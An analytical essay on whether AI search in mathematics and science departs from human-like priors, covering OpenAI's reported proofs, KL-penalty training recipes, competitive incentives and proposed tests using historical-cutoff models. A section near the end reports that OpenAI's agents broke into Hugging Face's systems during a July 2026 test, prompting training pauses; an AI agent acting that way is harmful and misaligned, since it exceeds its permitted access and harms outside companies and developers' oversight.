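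OpenAI's staff also shaped the search. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Splitting the work this way protects against a mistaken consensus and at most doubles the cost. When about 100 agents solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity, the staff gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved agents from other problems to join them. They also used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others. About 10,000 agents found the proof after 88 hours, writing some 130 billion tokens. Quanta Magazine reports Bubeck's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars, at least ten thousand times the average for the Astra results.

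Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced several closely related results, obtained with AI models, about twelve hours earlier. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI began its work after hearing about theirs. OpenAI says that a rumour prompted its effort, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it became public. The company thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. If so, the model might have recombined unpublished ideas, which would appear to be its own because a literature search would not find them.

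### What a Lean certificate certifies

Lean accepted a formal version of the Navier–Stokes proof within a day. On 11 September the Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled", but it intends to take its time evaluating the result and assigning credit. Independent mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page proof when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote later that month.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, then showed that the written proof and the Lean proof are different. They explain the danger with a small example. Somebody wants to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and wrongly factorizes it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked Astra to put this faulty argument into Lean, and it returned a correct proof with the right factors. Lean accepted that proof, but the original argument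 was still wrong.

One estimate in OpenAI's paper controls a given number of derivatives of a solution using four more derivatives of the input, while the matching Lean theorem needs five more. Another estimate has a different bound in Lean and a substantially different proof. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that Lean hasn't checked the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The theorem therefore has strong support, but the paper's explanation of which ideas prove it may be one that nobody has fully checked.

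### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, again by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs by late November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

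Experts disagree about how much the results matter. Michael Douglas of Harvard said that their publication began a new era and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty number theory manuscripts and considered seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. So few of the proofs have been studied that nobody can yet say what share contain a new idea.

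On 26 October OpenAI claimed further results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. It also claimed that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem. On 10 November a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists checked whether the Lean version, about a million lines of code, matched the problem. They did not claim to understand fully the 1,147-page written proof, which remained unpublished.

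The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped to formulate the official problem, found Balaban's programme very complex but saw no obvious obstacle in it. He believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the proof was held up by a lack of skilled labour, which a search with a human-like prior could supply.

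### Which discoveries would not show up

Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, of which the company says there are thousands. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* notes that the October release included data on how many problems the model attempted. But a total doesn't show which kinds of problem the model failed to solve. If it solved 372 problems and failed on 5,000, it solved about 7%. If that 7% were the problems that known techniques could solve, the list of successes would make recombination look more powerful than it is. Wood adds that published successes leave out every time an AI claimed to have a proof and was wrong.

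People chose most of the famous problems and could state them using existing concepts. Solving such a problem may still require new concepts, but nobody in 1905 could have listed general relativity as an open problem. The October manuscripts may be a partial exception, because several mathematicians told Scientific American that they suspect the model posed some of the questions itself. They said those questions were too specialized, or ran too much against expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI did not reply when the magazine asked.

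The problems also have checkable answers. Litt observes that many people in his field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, work on long research programmes instead of separate problems, and he wrote in May that AI had so far had minimal impact there. Gowers expects AI to soon become good at building theories and formulating definitions, but a definition has no proof for Lean to check, and its value may take years to become clear.

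These results also don't isolate the effect of a human-like prior. OpenAI has described what its models achieved in much more detail than how it trained them, and heavy reinforcement learning could have moved their proposals far from human text. The proofs that experts have traced have parts that look human, which suggests that the models hadn't moved far, but this sample may be skewed because experts have mostly traced the proofs they could follow.

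The second half of the Yang–Mills problem, proving that the theory predicts no massless particles, remains open. Witten sees nothing like Balaban's work for a model to build on for this half, and guesses, at the risk of sounding foolish, that a solution is "pretty far off".

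## Whether competition rewards broader search

Competition will push developers towards less human-like search only if they expect it to be profitable. A developer who searches further from human-like proposals must get more value per dollar than a search that stays close to them would give, and must capture enough of that value before being copied. Rivals who stay close to human-like proposals must be unable to reach the same results at a similar cost. The gain must also exceed the extra cost of checking, explaining and selling results that people find strange.

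Suppose a broad search costs $20 million and finds something worth $100 million, while an anchored search costs $10 million and finds something worth $60 million. The broad search earns $30 million more. If competitors copy either result so quickly that the developer keeps only half its value, the difference shrinks to $10 million. If the broad search's stranger result also costs another $15 million to check and explain, the anchored search earns $5 million more.

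### Training without a KL penalty

Published recipes for training reasoning models are the most direct evidence of pressure to weaken the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to a reference model during training. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys attempts to reproduce the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It describes at least five projects that trained without the penalty, as well as experiments suggesting that the penalty kept models from writing longer solutions. Two other projects kept the penalty and also reported substantial improvements.

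*DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and two universities, drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. Qwen2.5-32B scored 50% on the 2024 AIME after training with DAPO and 30% after ordinary GRPO. But the paper attributes all 20 points to five other changes and gives no figure for dropping the penalty.

One of DAPO's changes to GRPO helps unlikely proposals. GRPO usually stops a token's probability from rising by more than about 20% in one round of training, so a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% and would need 22 rounds at that rate to reach 50%. DAPO raises the limit to 28%, which shortens this to 16 rounds. The change added two points to the score. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses DAPO throughout training so that a rare success, such as a bug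 fix that passes every test, can have a large effect on the model.

Skywork, another developer, tested the penalty separately. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 pulled a seven-billion-parameter model back towards its reference model, and its AIME score then hardly improved. The effect is surprisingly strong, because in theory such a small coefficient allows enormous changes in probability. Problems the model always solves or always fails give it no signal, so the penalty may have been the only influence on those attempts. Skywork trained its released models without a penalty.

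Other experiments give less reason to drop the penalty. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that it made only a small difference. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without a penalty, and a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. *Euston* (2026), which trains a small model to judge mathematical statements without flattering the user, also uses a very weak penalty. It sets the coefficient at 0.001 so that the model can change more freely, then tests whether the model's general abilities have suffered.

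These recipes show that developers will loosen the anchor to gain a few points on a benchmark, but not that they gain from searching more broadly. The benchmark problems have known answers, and training on them often makes a model's attempts less varied. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews the evidence for this loss of variety and treats the KL penalty as a remedy, so a developer who removes the anchor can end up with a narrower search.

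### What DeepSeek gained and gave back

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), imitating human reasoning limits a model to what its human examples can teach and prevents it from exploring better, "non-human-like reasoning pathways". DeepSeek therefore trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no human demonstrations of how to reason. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which tried similar training on a range of models, also found signs that starting from demonstrations may limit advanced reasoning.

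R1-Zero still depended on human data. DeepSeek built it on a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and e-books, including much mathematics and code. DeepSeek suggests that this pretraining let the model generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Training also penalized divergence from a reference model, with a KL coefficient of 0.001, but replaced that reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, or about 25 times over 10,400 steps.

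R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek wanted its next model, R1, to be more useful, so it started with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It also rewarded the model for keeping to one language. That reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
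|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad, 2024 | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Win rate in comparisons of answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 87.6% |
| Editing code (Aider-Polyglot) | 12.2% | 53.3% |

R1 received several other kinds of training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the human-like examples. But customers would probably buy R1, because it was far better at following instructions and writing answers that a judge preferred. R1-Zero did better on only a few technical tests.

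By the end of 2025, DeepSeek was setting a different strength for each kind of task for the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to a reference model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The company still rewarded the model for consistent language so that people could read its output, and found that excluding very unlikely tokens during sampling also helped keep the language consistent.

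Readability matters less when a buyer needs only the result. A chip designer can use a faster circuit without knowing how a program found it, if the tests are good. A hospital choosing a treatment, or a board approving a merger, will want reasons it can examine. Even a buyer who trusts the result may prefer a model that is easier to work with. In late 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and he kept using mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (*AI #197*). This is one user's impression, and he doesn't attribute it to weaker anchoring, but it shows how a more intelligent model can fail to win a customer.

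### A billion-dollar bet on learning without human data

David Silver has made a much larger bet on less human-like search. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), by the company's law firm, Cooley, gives its mission as creating a "superlearner that discovers all knowledge from its own experience". Huang and Lin confirm that this means using no human data. *Ineffable Intelligence*, by another investor, Lightspeed, adds that the system learns by interacting with engineering environments. If these environments can score its attempts easily, the company will be starting in the kind of setting where earlier systems did best without human examples.

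Nvidia, Google and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund also invested, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing power. Google can therefore profit from Silver's success without changing how it trains its own models.

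Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) noted that Ineffable had no established commercial product when it raised the money. In September it hired six senior people, whom it calls cofounders. Four came from Google DeepMind, and three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (2026) described their roles but reported no results from the company's research.

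The funding shows only that investors think the approach might work, since one chance in 200 of creating a company worth $1 trillion would justify a valuation of $5 billion. Huang and Lin call the bet "genuinely contrarian", which suggests that most of the industry doesn't yet see a competitive need to abandon human data. In November, Zvi's *AI #193* put OpenAI's valuation at $1.25 trillion, nearly 250 times Ineffable's. Much of that difference reflects OpenAI's existing business, but investors haven't concluded that starting from human text is a losing strategy.

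Competition may even discourage this kind of research inside large companies. Jerry Tworek helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models before he left to found Core Automation. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports his view that fundamental research into models that keep learning is no longer possible at a company as commercial as OpenAI. He may be biased because he started a rival, but a company that has to satisfy customers this quarter has an obvious reason to improve the models it already sells. Start-ups can do the fundamental research instead, as long as their investors are patient.

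### Whether anchored rivals can keep up

The leading general models still start by learning to predict text. OpenAI recently published figures on how well its successive base models do this and suggested using the figures to track progress. The models that produced the mathematical results of 2026 came from companies that build on such base models, so companies that start from human text are not obviously falling behind. However, reinforcement learning may have taken the models' proposals far from that text.

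A rival may also be able to copy a discovery instead of making it. In November, Zvi described OpenAI's Astra as the new favourite target of "massive fraudulent distillation", the practice of training one model on another's answers without permission. Yue and colleagues' experiments with imitation showed that distillation can teach a model more than particular answers. A company could therefore pay for a broad search whose results its rivals soon add to a human-like prior.

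How long the advantage lasts depends on what the search finds. A published theorem is available to everyone at once. A patent can protect a drug for years, and a company can keep a chip layout or a trading method secret. Even a lead of a few months may matter if the developer uses the discovery to make the next one sooner, but that is also true of a lead from anchored search.

### How science rewards unusual work

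Scientists have long competed to make the best discoveries, and their careers show how an unusual approach can be valuable without benefiting the person who takes it. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan examined this in *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), using research papers published in 2001 across all fields. They counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs that had little in common. About 11% of papers were novel, and the top 1% in each field counted as highly novel.

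In the long run, highly novel papers were more likely to be among the most cited 1% in their field. Their citations also varied more, so many received few. In the first few years, novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited, and they typically appeared in less prestigious journals than expected. A scientist who applies for a job three years after publishing a novel paper might therefore look worse for having written it.

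Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans reached a similar conclusion in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015). They analysed about 6.4 million abstracts in biomedicine and chemistry, and built a network linking chemicals that appeared in the same abstract. A paper could introduce a new chemical, make a new link or return to an old one. More than 60% of papers made no new link. Innovative papers received more citations on average, but the researchers estimated that the extra citations did not make up for the greater risk of failing to publish. That estimate is less secure than the citation counts, because a database of published papers doesn't include the projects that failed.

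AI developers face some of the same incentives, but a failed project does them less harm. If an unusual project has a 10% chance of success, a scientist with time for five before her next job application has a 59% chance of seeing them all fail. A company that can afford 100 attempts can expect about ten successes, so it can accept risks that would be foolish for the scientist, provided the average attempt is worth more than it costs. Slow recognition is harder for companies to overcome, since a start-up can run out of money before customers realize that its strange product is better.

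### Strategy in business, diplomacy and war

The rewards for an unexpected plan can be much larger in business or war than in science. A company that enters a market before its rivals see the opportunity may dominate it for years, and an army that attacks where nobody expects it may win before the defenders can respond. But it is much harder in those fields to tell in advance which surprising plans are good.

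Suppose a new strategy raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%. A developer needs about 194 independent trials to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. AlphaGo Zero played that many games about every ten seconds in its first three days. A company that enters one new market a year would need nearly two centuries, during which markets and competitors would change.

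Without enough trials, a search has to rely on someone's judgement or on a simulator someone built, and considering more plans then helps much less. Suppose the true values of plans and the evaluator's errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point.

| Standard deviation of the evaluator's errors | True value of the best-scoring of 10 plans | True value of the best-scoring of 1,000 plans |
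|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 1.5 points above average | 3.1 points above average |
| 3 points | 0.5 points above average | 1.0 point above average |

Making the search 100 times broader gains 1.6 points with the accurate evaluator but only half a point with the poor one. Yet the poor evaluator scores its top plan of the 1,000 more than ten points above average. A competitor may therefore adopt broader search because it seems worthwhile, even when it isn't. The incentive claim depends on developers believing in the gain, and a bad evaluator is likely to make them overestimate it.

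Testing AI advice on real businesses is slow. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested an AI mentor based on GPT-4 in a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. The mentor made no difference to revenue and profit on average, but businesses that had been doing well did better with it, and those that had been doing badly did worse. The experiment tested ordinary advice, and testing thousands of unusual strategies in the same way would be impractical.

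War games are cheaper to run but harder to score. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with more than 200 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The two groups broadly agreed, but differed significantly on particular actions. The study measured how closely the models resembled the experts, but could not determine whose choices would have worked better in a real crisis.

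### What surprise is worth against an opponent

Go offers stronger evidence that an unfamiliar strategy can be highly effective. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), they report that their best attack won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It led KataGo to misjudge large groups of surrounded stones. The attacking program played poorly by ordinary standards, and human amateurs could beat it. People also learned the method and used it to beat KataGo.

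KataGo's developers responded by training it on such positions. Later researchers tested several defences and found that some stopped the known attacks, but none stopped new attacks trained against the improved programs. Adapting to one surprise therefore doesn't always protect an opponent from the next. However, these attackers could practise as often as they liked against an opponent that didn't change while they trained. A general or a chief executive seldom has a copy of the opponent to practise against, and each real attempt also gives the opponent information.

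Air combat falls between Go and real war because engineers can simulate aircraft fairly well. In 2020 the American defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The AI used aggressive head-on gun attacks, which air force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. It also had perfect information about its opponent's position. When DARPA later tested AI pilots in a real aircraft with people on board, it made them follow the safety rules, which removed some of the unusual tactics that had worked in simulation.

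Strategy often requires cooperation as well. The Diplomacy agents did best when they used human data to predict the other players, and a government planning a surprise still has to persuade its own officials and allies to carry it out. The incentive for broader search is therefore strongest in contests where one side can simulate its plans accurately and carry them out largely on its own. Cyberattacks fit this description better than diplomacy does, because an attacker can test an attack on a copy of the target's software and see at once whether it works.

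### Whether the pauses of 2026 bear on the claim

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

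These pauses are evidence that dangerous behaviour can delay a developer and lose it sales, even in a close race. If less anchored search makes such behaviour more common, those delays and lost sales will count against it. But the delays were short. By November, Zvi's *AI #195* was discussing new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

The pauses are weak evidence of whether developers will prefer broader search. An agent can break into a company using methods that any experienced hacker would recognize, so a prior that stays close to human proposals might not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but it could meet that condition by isolating its agents better, without anchoring them more strongly to human proposals. A general slowdown would delay both anchored and broader search,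 so developers would still choose between them based on which they expected to be more profitable.

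## Tests that would tell the views apart

Most of the evidence so far comes from work that researchers did for other reasons, such as winning games, proving theorems or selling models. Tests designed for this question could distinguish more clearly between the three positions, called here the departure, recombination and middle views.

### Asking an old model for a later discovery

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would count success as AGI, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. TIME (2025) described an earlier version, in which the system would get only the information Einstein had.

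The cutoff year determines how much of the discovery is left to make. Einstein took the first step in 1907, so a model with a 1911 cutoff would begin with that step already taken. A cutoff of 1906 would test the whole discovery.

Researchers would learn most by running the same model in three ways. First, they could give it only the problem and the measurements available at the time, such as the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Second, they could tell it to connect gravity with subjects from elsewhere in its training text, including curved geometry. Third, they could train it on whichever of its attempts best fitted the measurements, with no penalty for drifting from human text. The recombination view predicts that the plain prompt will succeed within a feasible number of attempts. The middle view predicts success mostly when the model is told which subjects to connect. The departure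 view predicts success only after training without the penalty, if a system that started from human text can succeed at all.

Success with the plain prompt would count against the departure view. If a model never proposed the theory but could use it correctly once someone explained it, that would count against the recombination view, because a general lack of ability couldn't explain the failure. If assigning subjects made no difference over many discoveries, the middle view would lose support. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, expects current models to fail. He argues that they are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal proof, but have no mechanism for forming new explanatory hypotheses, which he considers the hard part of discovering general relativity.

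Several groups have trained language models on historical text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest in the table below, trained on 260 billion tokens. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, built from a corpus of 54 billion tokens, and compares it with the others. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues asked each model about historical events and counted an answer as correct if it added accurate information to what the question gave, even if the date was wrong.

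| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Events before the cutoff recalled | Events after the cutoff recalled | School science questions (ARC-Easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% | 55.8% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% | 43.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% | 36.7% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 1.2% | 0.1% | 33.9% |
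| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.22 billion | 0.5% | 0.0% | 30.3% |

The low figures for later events are only mildly reassuring. Talkie failed to recall nearly half of the earlier events, so its failure to recall a later one is weak evidence that the event was missing from its training text. One leaked physics paper could also spoil the Einstein test without affecting the average. Levine and colleagues found that Talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, one of them about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running series that a library had dated by their first volume. Scientific journals are also long-running series, so this mistake would do the most harm in the field Hassabis wants to test.

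GPT-1900 comes in several versions, some of which its developer trained further with reinforcement learning for discovery. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model's training data includes some material from after 1900. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the card for another version, lists training on physics texts from before 1905. *GPT-1905* is a separate model of the same size, with a training cutoff just before special relativity. Anyone who reports a rediscovery by one of these models has to show which texts that version was trained on.

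Language is another problem. TypewriterLM's corpus is in English and Talkie's is mostly in English, but Einstein published his work on gravity in German. A model without that literature would lack many of the parts it needs under the recombination view.

The closest result to a discovery so far is modest. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on text from before 1931 a few examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and gave them 100 attempts at each programming problem. The models solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improves slowly with scale. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model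 about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Even that model would be much weaker than those behind the mathematical results of 2026, so for now a failure on general relativity would be little evidence about human-like priors.

Other designs allow more training text. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that learned from general English with the astronomy removed, then from astronomy written before Copernicus. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead give modern models landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's vocabulary. Researchers can test the strongest models this way, but a model may recognize a famous solution even when the puzzle avoids its name. A recent cutoff, like the one in Artiles and colleagues' frozen pre-2025 test, leaves more text to learn from but fewer transformative discoveries to look for.

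### Measuring how improbable an idea was

A researcher could also use a model that predates the discovery to measure p, the probability that one attempt contains the key step. This would show how unlikely the step was under the model's prior, even if sampling until it appeared would take too much compute.

Suppose a sentence stating the key step has 30 tokens, with an average log-probability of −2 nats per token. The sentence then has a log-probability of −60 nats, or a probability of about 9 × 10^-27. Sampling that exact sentence would take about 10^26 attempts.

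But the mathematician or physicist doesn't need that exact sentence. The probability of the idea is the sum over every wording w that expresses it:

p(idea) = Σ p(w).

If each of the sentence's 30 tokens has four equally likely choices that keep the meaning, the idea has 4^30 wordings, or about 10^18. Adding the probabilities of all these wordings raises the log-probability by 30 × log 4 = 41.6 nats, from −60 to −18.4. The expected number of attempts falls to about 99 million. At a cent each, those attempts would cost about $1 million, compared with about a trillion trillion dollars for the exact sentence. Scoring only the textbook wording will make nearly every discovery seem practically impossible, which wrongly favours the departure view.

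*Chronologic* (2026) gives evidence that wording matters this much in practice. In some of its tests, models choose between continuations of historical texts by likelihood. Models trained mainly on recent text sometimes did worse than random guessing, because the answers were long enough for style to decide the result and these models rated modern-sounding answers as more likely than authentic ones.

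Researchers can't list 10^18 wordings, but they can sample attempts and have a judge count those that contain the idea. For rarer ideas, they can work in stages. Suppose one attempt in 500 gives up the assumption that geometry is fixed, and one in 2,000 of the continuations from that point reaches the key step. The probability of reaching the idea by this route is then one in a million, which tens of thousands of samples are enough to estimate. Other routes may reach the same idea, so this is a lower limit on p. The judge also has to be very accurate, because if it wrongly accepts one attempt in 10,000, it will accept about a hundred false discoveries for each real one.

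Testing a model in stages also helps to separate the views. Suppose a model connects gravity with curved geometry only once in 10^8 attempts, but works out the key argument once in 100 attempts when a prompt supplies that connection. The middle view predicts this result. If the model still could not work out the argument when given the connection, that would support the departure view. For the recombination view to hold, the product of the two probabilities must be high enough that the model would be likely to succeed within a feasible number of attempts.

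Famous discoveries are a poor sample on their own, because people chose them after seeing how they turned out. Researchers should also measure the probability of minor discoveries from the same years and of ideas that failed. If breakthroughs were no less probable than minor discoveries, the departure view would lose its main premise. The wording of the prompt could also bias the measurement, since "explain gravity using geometry" reveals much of the answer.

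Levine and colleagues applied a similar method to historical events rather than ideas. They gave Talkie nearly 5,000 short event descriptions and measured how surprising each was in bits per byte, the negative log-probability (base 2) of the text divided by its length in bytes. Surprise rose after the 1930 cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Small differences on this scale have a large effect on sampling, because an extra 0.2 bits per byte adds up to 20 bits over a 100-byte description, making the model about a million times less likely to generate that description.

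However, the rise may not come from the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which tests a classical Chinese model, finds that surprise also rises in models of older text that have no 1840 cutoff. The rise also begins before the cutoff, because the model's main sources become sparse after 1820. Similarly, an idea could look improbable because the training text contains little about its subject.

Scientific language models with recent cutoffs may be better tools. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained on papers, patents and web text from that year or earlier. Researchers could use them to track how a combination of concepts became more expected as its discovery approached. These models fill in missing words instead of writing whole arguments, so they can't estimate p directly.

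*Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* combines a quality score with the share of short word sequences in a model's output that never appeared in its training data. Larger models scored higher, mostly because their quality improved. But the measure would count an old idea in new words as original. OpenAI's success-rate chart for the unit distance problem comes closest to measuring p for a real discovery, although OpenAI may have trained the model far beyond imitation.

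### Changing only the proposals

A fair comparison of priors would give several searches the same computing budget and evaluator, and change only the source of the proposals. The sources could include a base model, versions trained with strong, weak and no penalties for drift, a model assigned combinations of topics, and a generator that never saw human data. Researchers could imitate an evaluator that can be used only sparingly by limiting each search to 1,000 checks on a problem that is easy to check. This would let them vary how scarce evaluation is while keeping the task the same.

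An experiment that tests only one number of checks could support either side, because changing that number can reverse the result. Suppose each proposal from an anchored search has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a good idea and a 1 in a billion chance of being a great one. For a broad search, both chances are 1 in a million. With 1,000 checks, the anchored search has a 63% chance of finding a good idea and the broad search has a 0.1% chance. With ten million checks, the anchored search still has only a 1% chance of finding a great idea, but the broad search is almost certain to find one.

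The departure view predicts that the least human-like searches will pull ahead as the budget grows. If anchored searches won on many difficult tasks at every feasible budget, that would count against it. If a broad search reliably won when few checks were available, that would count against the recombination view. The middle view predicts that results will peak at a moderate distance from human proposals, so steady improvement all the way to either extreme would count against it.

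Computing budgets are hard to equalize, because a model trained on human text benefits from centuries of human work that its computing budget leaves out. Researchers could report results with and without the compute used for pretraining. They should also check the winning proposals with a second evaluator that the searches never used, in case the broad search is only better at finding proposals that the first evaluator overrates.

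In a simpler comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of Talkie with the same design and amount of computation, but on web text. The twin did better on standard tests, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. However, the training texts differed in quality as well as subject matter, and models trained on raw machine transcriptions of old pages learn only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. AlphaStar's ablation also varied the use of human data within one system, though in a single game.

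Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, compared ways of proposing research questions in astronomy. Each method could consult only papers from before a cutoff, and Mao then used the same procedure to judge what later papers did with each method's questions. In sets of 125 questions, later papers took up 96% of those that came from prompting a language model directly, but answered only 15%. They answered 39% of the questions from a method that started with the structure of the published evidence. They also refuted the claim behind 13% of that method's questions, which never happened with direct prompting.

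This suggests that a model's ordinary proposals follow a field's interests but are not especially good at identifying the questions it will settle. That gives some support to steering the proposals, as the middle view recommends. But narrow questions are easier to answer than important ones. The language model may also have learned from papers published after the cutoff. Mao repeated the comparison at four cutoffs, one of them late enough to rule out learning from later papers, and the advantage remained.

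### Tracing the sources of a discovery blind

Alon and colleagues traced the ideas behind the unit distance proof, but they knew that an AI had written it. In a blind version of this exercise, experts would receive discoveries by people and by AI, rewritten in the same style, without being told which were which. For each important step, they would name the closest earlier work and decide whether the step was standard in the field, borrowed from another field or without precedent. Two groups would trace every discovery independently.

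Developers would also register their problems, budgets and evaluators before the search, then publish the failures. On the recombination view, nearly all steps should have clear precedents, and people should later solve many of the failed problems with known methods. On the middle view, the parts should have precedents in fields that seldom cite each other. On the departure view, the most important results should contain steps that experts can't trace to earlier work, and the number of such steps should rise as developers loosen the anchor to human-like proposals.

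A large share of untraceable steps in the best results would count against both the recombination view and the middle view. If such steps were no more common in the best results than in minor ones, that would count against the departure view. To tell the recombination and middle views apart, experts would have to judge how likely researchers were to combine the sources, and they would need to study many discoveries. If they traced every step in five discoveries, up to 45% of similar discoveries could still contain an untraceable step, at 95% confidence. Getting that limit below 5% would take about 60 fully traced discoveries.

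Hindsight is the main danger, because an expert who looks hard enough can find a precedent for almost anything. The organizers would have to fix the size of a "step" in advance and include human discoveries whose history is well known. Such judgements can be very unreliable. In Mao's study, two people who labelled the outcomes of research questions had a kappa of only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With two equally common labels, that would mean agreeing on about 58% of items. The strongest AI models had a kappa of 0.60 with one another, so checking them only against each other would have made the labels look much more reliable than they were.

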